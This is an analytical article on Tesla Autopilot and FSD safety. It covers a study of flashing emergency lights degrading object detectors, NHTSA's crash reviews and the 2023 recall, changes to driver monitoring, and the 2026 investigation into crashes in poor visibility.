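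The researchers recorded video with cameras from seven driver-assistance products: the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, one from another Level 2 system whose maker they did not name, and five from simpler devices by HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They then ran the footage through four freely available object detectors, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They did not test Tesla's own detection software, and they warn that their results may not apply to it.

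An object detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system ignores anything below a chosen threshold. In one experiment, the Model 3's camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with flashing red and blue lights on only in the second half. The detectors' scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but once they came on, the scores from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In the most striking pair of frames, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

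Further experiments linked the swings to the flashes. A light sensor measured about 1.3 flashes a second from one set of blue lights, and the confidence scores of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate. The researchers attribute this to flare, in which light from a bright lamp scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image. The effect was strongest in the dark. Faster R-CNN's lowest score dropped from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in darkness.

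The type of light also affected detection. Faster R-CNN still detected the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in about 90 percent of frames with the blue set, but its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20 percent of frames with the red and blue set. The researchers tried three programs that track objects from frame to frame, but none compensated for the lost detections.

The proposed fix, called Caracetamol, runs two detectors on each frame. The original detector examines the original frame, while a copy retrained on night images with artificial emergency lights added examines a version from which a "denoiser" has removed the flare. The system combines the results, so it keeps everything the original detector finds.

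Feldman and colleagues tested the retrained detectors on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The table compares each original detector with the version that both used the denoiser and was retrained on images with computer-drawn lights.

| Detector | Average confidence, before → after | Lowest confidence, before → after | Share of scores above 0.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 51% → 100% |
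| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 47% → 56% |

The gains for the first two are large, and the denoiser added only about five milliseconds per frame, but the effects of such a correction can be unpredictable. Faster R-CNN reached 0.80 with retraining alone, so it hardly needed the denoiser. YOLOv3 needed both, because retraining alone raised its average only to 0.54 and the denoiser alone lowered it slightly. Retraining alone lowered SSD's average from 0.49 to 0.40.

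None of the reported measures counts false alarms. A detector that became more confident about everything would also score well, but a car using it might brake more often when nothing is there. The evaluation videos came from a collection that also supplied about 1,000 images for training the denoiser, so the test may have been easier than one with new scenes. In the main experiments, the researchers measured detection of a car with lights on its roof, not whether a moving vehicle would brake in time.

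Even so, the study strengthens the case for Tesla's 2021 update. If flashing lights hide a fire engine from the vehicle detector, a separate detector for the lights might still let the car slow down before it recognises the vehicle. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately when flashing lights were in the scene. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. Neither reply shows whether Tesla's software had this weakness.

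### Adding a detector or retraining the network

A detector for one cue, such as flashing lights, is comparatively easy to add and test. Engineers can collect examples of the cue, measure how often the detector finds it, and leave the rest of the software unchanged. If the detector fails, the car should behave roughly as it did before. But it helps only where the cue appears, and every new kind of hazard may need another detector.

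Retraining the whole network can help with hazards that nobody listed. The early layers of a vision network turn an image into features, such as edges, surfaces and distances, and the later layers use those features to detect objects or choose a path. If retraining produces features that separate solid objects from the background more reliably, the car may get better at detecting fire engines, trailers and fallen ladders all at once. But every behaviour that relies on those features can also get worse, as SSD's results illustrate on a small scale. The developer therefore has to retest the whole system, including situations that already worked.

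Tesla's FSD version 15, which began reaching a first group of customers on 21 November 2026, combines the two approaches. The release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe an upgraded "vision encoder", the part of the network that turns images into features. Tesla trained it on millions of internet videos "for improved generalization and data efficiency" and uses the same encoder in its robotaxis and humanoid robot. The upgrade is designed to be about as general as a perception change can be.

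The same notes also list specific things the car should now handle better, including small animals, road debris, chains, potholes and deep standing water, and describe a new function that slows the car for speed cameras. Some of these improvements could result from the better encoder and others from extra training data for each item, but the notes don't specify which. If Tesla collected thousands of clips of chains across driveways, better detection of chains isn't evidence that the car will also notice a rope.

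Tesla claims that the encoder improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25, but the notes don't define a critical intervention or give the baseline. Tesla's announcement instead describes the gain as "25x better handling of safety critical cases". Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, wrote that version 15 was 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet. This suggests that version 14 is the baseline, but it introduces a third measure. A system can need fewer interventions because it drives more smoothly or chooses better lanes, without getting better at detecting a stationary lorry.

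No driver could check the claimed 25-fold improvement from experience. If version 14 needed one critical intervention every 10,000 miles, version 15 would need one every 250,000 miles, or about one every 21 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Only Tesla has the data to compare the versions over enough miles. The comparison would also have to account for driver behavior, because version 15 monitors attention less strictly in its faster driving modes, and drivers who watch less may intervene less.

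### How to recognise a general improvement

A perception change is general in design if it improves detection of solid objects in the car's path regardless of their type, lighting or direction of travel. The 2016 radar software and the version 15 encoder fit this description, as does the braking for stationary objects in the car's path that, according to NHTSA, Tesla had added by January 2017. Automatic braking for crossing vehicles is narrower, but still broader than a detector for flashing lights.

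A design meant to work generally may still fail in particular cases. A year after NHTSA described the braking for stationary objects, the Model S in Culver City hit a parked fire engine. Koopman warns that retraining may not correct even the failure it targets. That warning applies especially to version 15, in which Tesla says it upgraded every part of an end-to-end network.

The most direct evidence would come from a held-out test using objects that Tesla had neither named in its release notes nor specially collected for training, such as an overturned caravan, a horsebox across the road or a fallen mattress. If version 15 detected these earlier than version 14, at motorway speed and in poor light as well as by day, the better encoder would be the most likely explanation. If it improved only on chains, debris and the other listed items, the release would look more like a set of patches for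 specific scenarios.

Such a test should also report false braking. Engineers can make a car brake for 95 hazards in 100 instead of 80 by lowering the confidence threshold, without making it better at detecting them. If false braking rises from once in 10,000 miles to once in 1,000, the car may just be braking on weaker evidence. A fair comparison sets both versions to the same rate of false braking and then counts the hazards each one misses.

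NHTSA has already run a test for crossing lorries that others could copy. After the Williston crash, it placed a realistic artificial vehicle across the path of the Model S and the Mercedes, and neither responded effectively. Repeating the test with each major software version, at several speeds and with trailers of different shapes, would show, before another crash, whether Tesla had fixed the weakness.

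## The 2023 recall and the problem of inattentive drivers

A parked fire engine, a crossing trailer and a child getting off a school bus pose three different problems for a car's software, but a driver who is watching the road can handle all three by braking when the car doesn't slow down.

Tesla's December 2023 recall addressed supervision by the driver, the safeguard that all these crashes had in common. Whether it could work as a general fix depends largely on how a car measures its driver's attention.

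### How a car checks its driver

Sensors in a car can only detect things that usually accompany attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointing forward.

A torque sensor in the steering measures how hard the driver is twisting the wheel. A resting hand pulls the wheel slightly to one side, and the software treats that small force as a sign that the driver is ready. If the force is missing for too long, the car displays a warning, then adds a sound and can switch Autosteer off. When two hands pull equally on opposite sides, the forces cancel out, so a careful driver may get a warning. The sensor may also miss a driver who is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel. AgriNews (2023) reported that some drivers deliberately fooled Tesla's hands-on-wheel check and found it easy.

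A cabin camera provides better evidence, because software can estimate from the image where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. But sunglasses, darkness or a covered lens can prevent a clear view of the face, and some Teslas have no cabin camera.

Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, warns in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that a driver can face forward with open eyes and still "be a million miles away".

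In a hypothetical example, a car checks its driver 1,000 times, and the driver is watching the road 900 of those times. The torque sensor triggers a warning in 10 percent of the attentive moments and 30 percent of the inattentive ones. The driver then gets 120 warnings, 90 of them while already watching the road, and 70 of the 100 inattentive moments pass without a warning. Three-quarters of the warnings teach the driver only that the wheel needs a nudge. A stricter threshold would catch more inattentive moments but would also produce more false warnings.

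### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA based its case for the recall on a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on at the time or shortly before. For the 446 crashes up to August 2022, the agency studied video from the cars' cameras, event data recorders and data logs in detail. For the other 510, reported over the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. Where it lacked video and logs, it assigned its assessment a confidence level based on the material Tesla said it had.

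| Type of crash | Detailed analysis, January 2018 to August 2022 | Supplement, August 2022 to August 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Car lost grip | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver accidentally overrode Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 |
| **All** | **446** | **510** | **956** |

In its closing summary, NHTSA said it set crashes aside because data was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. According to the detailed breakdown, the 489 crashes set aside also include 75 involving FSD Beta. The findings that led to the recall therefore concern Autopilot, not FSD.

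All 14 deaths in the three categories happened in frontal-plane crashes. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries in these crashes, but its table lists injuries only for the detailed group, so the true number is probably higher.

The evidence of inattention comes from the subsets of crashes with good data. NHTSA found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. A car at 70 miles an hour travels over 300 metres in ten seconds. Drivers steered about as late as they braked, with 78 percent steering in the last second before the crash or not at all, compared with 82 percent for braking.

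Two further findings suggest a shared cause. The drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria before they crashed, as in the smaller set of first-responder crashes. Drivers also reacted late or not at all with every version of Tesla's hardware. Tesla had changed its cameras, computers and radar over those years, so the pattern should have changed too if the only problem had been poor detection of one type of object.

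However, NHTSA had no matching comparison group of drivers without assistance, and people who crash into visible obstacles in ordinary cars may also react late. The 82 percent figure therefore shows that the driver safeguard failed in these crashes, but not how much Autopilot contributed to the failure.

Tesla argued that Autopilot made its customers safer. According to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, the company recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, and one per 1.4 million miles without it. But the two rates cover different kinds of driving, because Tesla intends Autosteer for motorways, which have no junctions or oncoming traffic, while people also drive manually through towns. NHTSA said that Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. The comparison would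 be more informative if Tesla matched the miles by road type, weather and age of car.

### Weak monitoring on a permissive system

NHTSA found that Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak for a system that let drivers do so much with it. A weak attention check may be adequate for a system that works only on motorways and often needs the driver's help. Autopilot was easy to switch on, steered firmly and worked on roads Tesla had not designed it for, all of which encouraged drivers to trust it.

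NHTSA compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". One difference was in the steering. When a driver using Autopilot tried to adjust the car's position, the wheel resisted, and enough force switched Autosteer off, which gave drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone. The rival systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

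The steering design also helps explain the crashes that followed accidental overrides. Of the 55 such crashes in the detailed analysis, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", because other manufacturers use words such as "assist" or "team" that imply the driver and the system share the work.

This diagnosis allows two kinds of general fix. Tesla could monitor drivers more strictly or make the system less permissive, for instance through the road restrictions the NTSB recommended in 2017. The second approach would not require measuring drivers' attention.

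### A recall without an agreed diagnosis

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings from 16 October to 4 December 2023, and Tesla decided on a recall the next day. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" of Autosteer. It estimates that all the recalled cars had the defect.

Tesla also wrote that it was acting to resolve the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA later wrote that its own work aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Tesla and NHTSA agree on the sentence about insufficient controls, but Tesla did not say which parts of the analysis it rejected. Tesla's filing lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported".

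Tesla and NHTSA disagree partly about the word "misuse". Tesla holds that the driver operates the car and is responsible for watching the road at all times, so a driver who looks away has misused a working product. NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, meaning that a manufacturer could predict it and should have designed for it. If people reliably stop watching a system that rarely needs them, the system has to be safe even when they aren't watching.

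In 2021 Tesla sent out the emergency-light update without naming any defect. The defect it named in the 2023 recall concerned driver supervision, and nothing in the remedy it described was meant to help the car detect a fire engine or a trailer.

### The five parts of the remedy

Tesla began releasing the remedy in December 2023 with software version 2023.44.30. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides the remedy into five parts.

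| Problem | Tesla's change | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion over whether Autosteer is on | An optional setting that engages Autopilot with one pull of the stalk and makes a steering override cancel cruise control as well | Accidental overrides, if the owner has chosen the setting |
| Use away from motorways | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls | Junctions with traffic controls |
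| Inattention immediately after switching on | More monitoring in the first moments | The start of each period of use |
| Inattention later in the drive | A one-week suspension for repeated violations | Any hazard, if the car detects the inattention |
| Alerts that are easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only | Any hazard, if an alert appears |

**The single-pull setting** addresses a shared cause, the confusion behind most of the override crashes. If both functions switch off together, the car slows noticeably and the driver can feel the change. But Tesla left the setting off in cars already on the road, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in Transport Topics how Tesla could call it a remedy if it "doesn't actually get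 turned on". The setting also makes Autopilot easier to engage, and NHTSA said that ease of engagement had helped make drivers overconfident.

The stricter checks near traffic controls are the narrowest part of the recall, since they apply to particular places rather than to inattention in general. In its filing, Tesla described additional checks both near traffic controls and outside motorways, which sounds broader than NHTSA's description. If NHTSA's description is right, the checks might do little on a road like the one in Delray Beach, which has many side roads and driveways. Tesla could have stopped Autosteer from working on such roads, but chose to warn drivers instead.

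**More monitoring after engagement** would have applied to the Delray Beach driver, who crashed about ten seconds after switching on Autosteer, but would not have helped the Walnut Creek driver, who had been using Autopilot for 12 minutes. Tesla later changed the sensitivity of this check and the period over which it measures attention. NHTSA noted the change but did not say whether it made the check stricter or looser, and planned to find out why Tesla had made it.

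The suspension is the most general of the five, because the prospect of losing Autopilot gives drivers a reason to behave on every road. But it is slow to take effect. A driver gets a strike for ignoring escalating alerts or for needing frequent warnings. Three strikes force Autopilot off, and three or five of these shutoffs lead to a suspension, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera. A driver could therefore collect nine or fifteen strikes before losing Autopilot for a week.

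The suspension also relies on the sensor, so every sensor mistake affects it. In the made-up example above, 70 of the 100 inattentive moments passed unnoticed, so they would not count toward a suspension. The threat of suspension may still deter some of them, because drivers don't know exactly what the car can detect. But it also gives drivers a reason to learn what the sensor registers as attention.

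The larger alerts have a similar limitation, because they can help only when an alert appears. In most of the first-responder crashes with detailed data, no attention alert appeared until the last minute.

The remedy passes the first test better than the emergency-light update did, because every part concerns the driver rather than one kind of obstacle. But most of it changes when the car warns the driver, how visibly, and what happens if the driver ignores the warning. The main weakness in the crash data was how the car measured attention, since these drivers had satisfied the check. More monitoring may improve the measurement if it requires steering input more often, but a distracted driver can provide that input without looking up.

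### Twenty crashes after the remedy

The remedy reached 90 percent of the recalled cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8 percent by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA figures. A car counts as remedied even if its single-pull setting is switched off.

When NHTSA opened its recall query in April 2024, it listed 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override.

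The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it made such crashes less common. In the supplementary part of its review, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these three types in about a year, or roughly 17 a month. At that rate, there would have been about 70 in the four months between the recall and the query. But the count of 20 was preliminary, crash reports can arrive late, and many cars didn't have the remedy for the full four months, so the remedy could have worked well or had no effect.

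The mix of crashes is slightly more informative. Frontal crashes made up 45 percent of the 20, losses of grip 30 percent and overrides 25 percent. In the original 467 crashes, the shares were 45, 31 and 24 percent. If one part of the remedy had been much more effective than the others, the crashes it targeted should have become a smaller share of the total. But with only 20 crashes, a few more or fewer of any type would change the shares substantially, and the mix had already varied during the review, with frontal crashes making up only 31 percent in its final year.

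NHTSA's engineers compared when the warnings began before and after the remedy, with the cabin camera obscured, and could not identify a difference. They did not report that the later warnings or the suspensions were unchanged, or that the remedy made no difference with a working camera. But drivers who cover the camera are among the people a recall about misuse most needs to reach, and for them the first warning seems to have come no sooner after the remedy.

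### Patches outside the recall

Tesla had also sent out two updates that were not part of the remedy. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning, in which the tyres lose contact with a wet road. The other addressed high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. Both are scenario-specific patches, which can be worth having. Slowing the car before it loses grip, for example, could prevent skids that even an attentive driver could not correct.

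NHTSA was concerned that Tesla had left these updates out of the recall, even though both related to crashes the agency had already raised. As in 2021, it asked whether Tesla would file a recall for them and, if not, why not. It also asked for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update, both of which are needed to judge a patch.

### What would show whether the reminders work

The rest of the letter amounts to a plan for evaluating the remedy. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week since the recall, separated into cars with and without the remedy. Because Tesla updated its cars at different times, the agency could compare the two groups in the same week, with the same weather and similar traffic:

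crashes per million Autopilot miles with the remedy ÷ crashes per million Autopilot miles without it

A ratio well below one would suggest that the remedy worked. The comparison would be imperfect, since Tesla planned to update some cars before others, and the groups may have had different hardware. NHTSA could correct for this by comparing cars with the same hardware, which it also asked Tesla to identify.

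The agency also wanted to know how many attention warnings the cars had issued. Those counts are difficult to interpret without another measure of attention. If warnings fall by half, drivers may be watching the road more, or they may have learned to nudge the wheel before the reminder appears. The number of crashes would be very different in these two cases.

An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning drivers to the old or new reminders and tracking where they look with a camera that isn't used for the warnings. The study would have to last for weeks, since people adapt to reminders. At the end, each driver could face an unexpected obstacle on a test track or in a simulator. If the new reminders improve supervision, drivers should look at the road more and brake sooner, not just touch the wheel more often.

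For each part of the remedy, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had tested the design with human participants and calculated how effective it was likely to be. It also asked about every job at Tesla that involved human factors, the study of how people use and misuse machines, and whether those jobs still existed. Koopman, an outside expert, told Transport Topics that he found it hard to believe much analysis lay behind the remedy, a view that Tesla's answers could support or refute.

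Tesla's answers were due by 1 July 2024. NHTSA aims to complete recall queries within eight months, so this one would have ended by the end of that year if it had met the target. No closing report appears to be public as of late 2026, and it is unclear whether the query is still active.

### Looser monitoring in America, stricter in Europe

Since the recall, Tesla's main changes to driver monitoring have been to FSD, which NHTSA's recall query does not cover. Loosening the rules for FSD therefore doesn't undo the remedy for Autopilot. But FSD, like Autopilot, is a Level 2 system and relies on the driver to pay attention.

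In 2024 Tesla switched FSD to monitoring drivers by cabin camera and stopped requiring American drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at any speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. This could improve supervision, since where a driver is looking is better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel. It could also slow the driver's response, because hands already on the wheel can steer sooner.

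Later changes were more clearly permissive. At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that within a month or two Tesla would in effect allow drivers to text while using FSD. A month later, when an owner asked about texting, Musk replied that it depended on the traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 US states, and NHTSA has since asked Tesla to explain Musk's post. In May 2026 Tesla released FSD version 14.3.3. Musk said it gave drivers considerably fewer attention warnings, according to Rambler's *Tesla ослабила слежку за водителем*.

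Fewer warnings aren't necessarily worse, because if Tesla removed mainly the false alarms, drivers would have more reason to take the remaining ones seriously. Version 15 includes one such change. According to Teslarati, its camera monitoring works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses. The same line of the release notes also lists less strict monitoring in the faster driving modes, where the car travels farther during each second the driver looks away.

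Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, reported that owners have posted videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while FSD drove. The videos don't show how common this is, but they show that driver monitoring can fail to stop it. Tesla has also promoted FSD to older people. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, pointed out that the 93-year-old in Tesla's advertisement must still watch the road, and that the people who need the system most may be least able to supervise it.

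In Europe the rules have become stricter. On 16 November 2026, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved an update to Tesla Assisted Driving, the European name for FSD. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* lists the main changes:

- The car warns an inattentive driver earlier.
- Inattention while the system is carrying out a manoeuvre counts as a full strike.
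- The driver must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour.

The RDW tested the update on a track and on public roads and found no adverse effects. It did not report whether drivers watched the road more closely. Still, the approval shows that Tesla can set stricter rules with the same type of camera, so the amount of inattention it allows in its American cars is partly a choice and not just a hardware limit.

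Looser monitoring affects every hazard, while perception may improve for only some. This weakens one defense Tesla could offer for the looser American rules, that a driver matters less if better perception lets the car miss fewer hazards. Suppose half of the crash risk comes from hazards that new software misses 25 times less often, and the software is no better at detecting the rest. With the same supervision, the total risk falls by almost half. If looser monitoring also doubles the chance that the driver misses a hazard, the total risk ends up 4 percent higher than before the update.

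## Updates meant to warn drivers when cameras cannot see

Looser monitoring is especially risky when the car's cameras can't see properly and the driver doesn't know it. FSD includes software meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver, so that a perception problem triggers closer supervision. NHTSA calls this function degradation detection.

A warning that the cameras cannot see could also be a general fix, since the software doesn't have to recognise the hazard. Digital Trends describes a driver who said FSD failed to slow for a moving train at a foggy level crossing, and he had to swerve at the last moment. A fog warning could have helped him even if Tesla had never trained its cars to detect trains in fog.

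### What the software has to notice, and when

A camera image of a road hidden by glare can look much like an image of an empty road, so the software has to distinguish between them. Possible signs of glare include washed-out areas of the image, lane markings that fade too close to the car, and vehicles that disappear while the software is tracking them.

The warning has to ignore conditions the car can cope with. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as a condition the car cannot clear, such as fog, dust or strong light. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights. Some bright light may not count either, because the cameras can adjust their exposure.

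A warning also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. Suppose a Tesla drives into fog at 60 miles an hour, and its cameras can make out a stopped car from 50 metres. A driver who first has to look up might take 2.5 seconds to start braking and then need about 45 metres to stop, for a total of roughly 110 metres. The alert therefore has to come about 60 metres before the cameras can see the stopped car, so the system can only trigger it by detecting the fog.

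The driver may see no farther through the fog than the cameras, but the alert still helps if it makes them slow down. At 40 miles an hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop in about 47 metres, just short of the obstacle. In low sun, taking over may help more, because a driver can lower the visor and see the road again.

A good warning makes the driver less likely to miss a hazard when the car is likely to miss it. It does not help with hazards that the car misses in good visibility. A detector for degraded visibility would probably have found nothing wrong before the Williston crash, which happened on a clear afternoon.

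The detector may also fail to generalise from one kind of poor visibility to another. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many of the detector's training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, the conditions in the known crashes. If engineers add examples of only those three, the detector might still miss wildfire smoke or the spray behind a lorry. They could check this by testing it on examples of smoke or spray that were left out of its training.

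### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla made radar a primary sensor in 2016. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Tesla stopped fitting front radar in May 2021, and Tesla engineers had reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars.

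Musk argued that the cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than useful information. This is plausible for the radar in those cars, which could not easily tell a stopped vehicle from a bridge. But in messages to Electrek's editor, Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He said no such radar existed, and the editor replied with examples.

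Fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar, but Tesla's old radar would have helped more with a slow van ahead in the fog than with a parked one.

Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it switched to cameras alone, and sent it to new and existing cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the agency's first investigation into the problem. The system's warning does not directly replace radar, because radar that works in fog may let the car brake for an obstacle by itself, while a warning leaves the driver to respond.

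### A death in Arizona and an update

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian near Rimrock, Arizona. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, and KQED reported that the victim was a 71-year-old woman. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA did not give Tesla's reason.

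NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. It covered about 2.4 million cars and began with four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes but still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

In 2024, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter of 2 July 2026. NHTSA did not establish whether this was part of the same update. Tesla may have wanted to make frequent alerts less annoying. But without the chime, a driver looking at a phone could miss the yellow message, in which case better detection would do little for the drivers who most need the warning.

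### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had been running it. NHTSA had asked a similar question about the emergency-light update in 2021 but never published an answer, so even this rough estimate is unusual.

Associated Press (2026) reported Tesla's estimate as meaning that three crashes would not have happened, which is a much stronger claim than saying the update would have affected them. An update can affect a crash by making the alert appear a second earlier, but the car may still hit the obstacle.

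An estimate like this can show whether new software would have responded differently to the same recorded events. If the old software gave no warning and the new software gives one six seconds before impact, the update has changed something that could matter. But several things limit what the estimate can show about safety:

- **The driver's response is a guess.** If an earlier alert would have led drivers to avoid the crash half the time, an update that affected three crashes would have prevented one or two.
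- **The sample is tiny.** Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the update could plausibly affect anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent of them.
- **Tesla may have designed the update around some of these crashes.** It already knew about the fatal one. NHTSA did not identify the three crashes, so it is unclear whether any of them amounts to a held-out test.
- **Crashes cannot reveal false alarms.** Software that warned drivers all the time would have warned them before every one of the nine.

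Tesla also had an interest in finding that its update worked, so the other six crashes are more informative than the three. If Tesla looked for an effect in all nine and found a possible one in only three, the update probably left much of the problem in place, though Tesla may have lacked the data to judge some of the six.

The estimate does not directly measure crashes after the update. To assess those crashes, NHTSA needs to know which cars had the new software and how far they drove with FSD on, and it has asked for both.

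### Why NHTSA opened an engineering analysis

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The upgrade is not a finding that the cars are defective.

NHTSA was mainly concerned that warnings came too late. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. The collision warnings in the emergency-scene crashes also usually came too late.

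Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If those vehicles were moving, Tesla's old radar was best suited to prevent this kind of failure. Losing track of a vehicle is also a sign that the cameras may no longer see well, so it could have triggered a warning.

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The missing crashes could be some of the most relevant ones, because if the software never registered the glare, the car's records may contain nothing to mark the crash as a visibility problem. The July letter's definition includes crashes where reviewers recognised the poor visibility only afterwards.

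In its opening summary of the new analysis, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", but did not explain what evidence it had on the updated version. It planned to examine six more recent incidents, which could be more useful than the original nine if the cars involved had the update.

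NHTSA has also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, which could cover the cameras, the braking and the warnings. By 2026 it was a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Tesla could in principle fix this narrower defect with better alerts, even if the cars remained just as likely to miss a vehicle in fog. But NHTSA is still asking about the cameras, including how far FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear conditions.

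### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

The July letter contains 24 numbered requests, several of which concern whether Tesla has repaired perception or only the warnings.

Tesla said during an April 2025 earnings call that **direct photon counting**, its new way of processing camera data, eliminated the degradation that glare causes. If so, it would fix perception itself, and the system would not need to hand control to the driver because of glare.

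The name suggests that the software uses raw readings from the camera sensor instead of images processed for people to view. That could preserve detail in very bright and dark areas. But it can't recover light that fog or dust scattered before it reached the lens, and it may struggle with flare inside the lens, which mixes with the rest of the scene before reaching the sensor. Even a complete solution to glare would therefore cover only some of the conditions that NHTSA is investigating.

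NHTSA asked which cars and software versions have the feature, what tests Tesla ran, and whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. It also asked whether Tesla had changed the thresholds for visibility warnings because of the feature. If engineers expect the cameras to handle glare, they may set the car to warn less often. That would be reasonable if the feature works as claimed, but otherwise drivers would lose warnings they still need.

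During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency has asked for the emails, test records and technical reports behind it.

The document is not public. Electrek argues that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects hazards that cameras miss. The title is consistent with that claim, but it doesn't indicate which radar Tesla studied, when, or in what conditions. A study from before 2021 would show what Tesla knew when it removed the radar, while a later one might be about whether to bring it back.

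The term "regressions" appears often as a metric in Tesla's internal documents on degradation detection. In software engineering, a regression is something that worked in one version and fails in the next. If Tesla uses the word this way, its records could show whether improvements to the warnings lasted through later updates. An FSD version that handles traffic better might still take longer to recognise fog than the previous version did. But in machine learning, "regression" can also mean predicting a number, such as a distance, so NHTSA asked Tesla to define the term and state whether the definition had changed. It also requested comparisons between versions and any tests in poor visibility from before and after the move to cameras alone.

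NHTSA's questions about false alarms may be the most useful for judging the update. The agency asked how often each of two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", correctly detected poor visibility, missed it, or reported it when conditions were fine. The second version may be the update that Tesla began in June 2024, but the letter does not confirm this. NHTSA also asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what Tesla had given up in exchange. A detector may give fewer false alarms only because it is slower to react, including to real fog.

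The letter also distinguishes alerts that the driver sees or hears from those that only the car records. If a car recorded poor visibility without telling the driver, better detection would not have helped, because the failure was in deciding whether to warn.

Some of NHTSA's questions concern Tesla's advertising. The agency quoted Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions", and asked whether they were accurate. A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over when a yellow warning message appears.

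### No public answers yet

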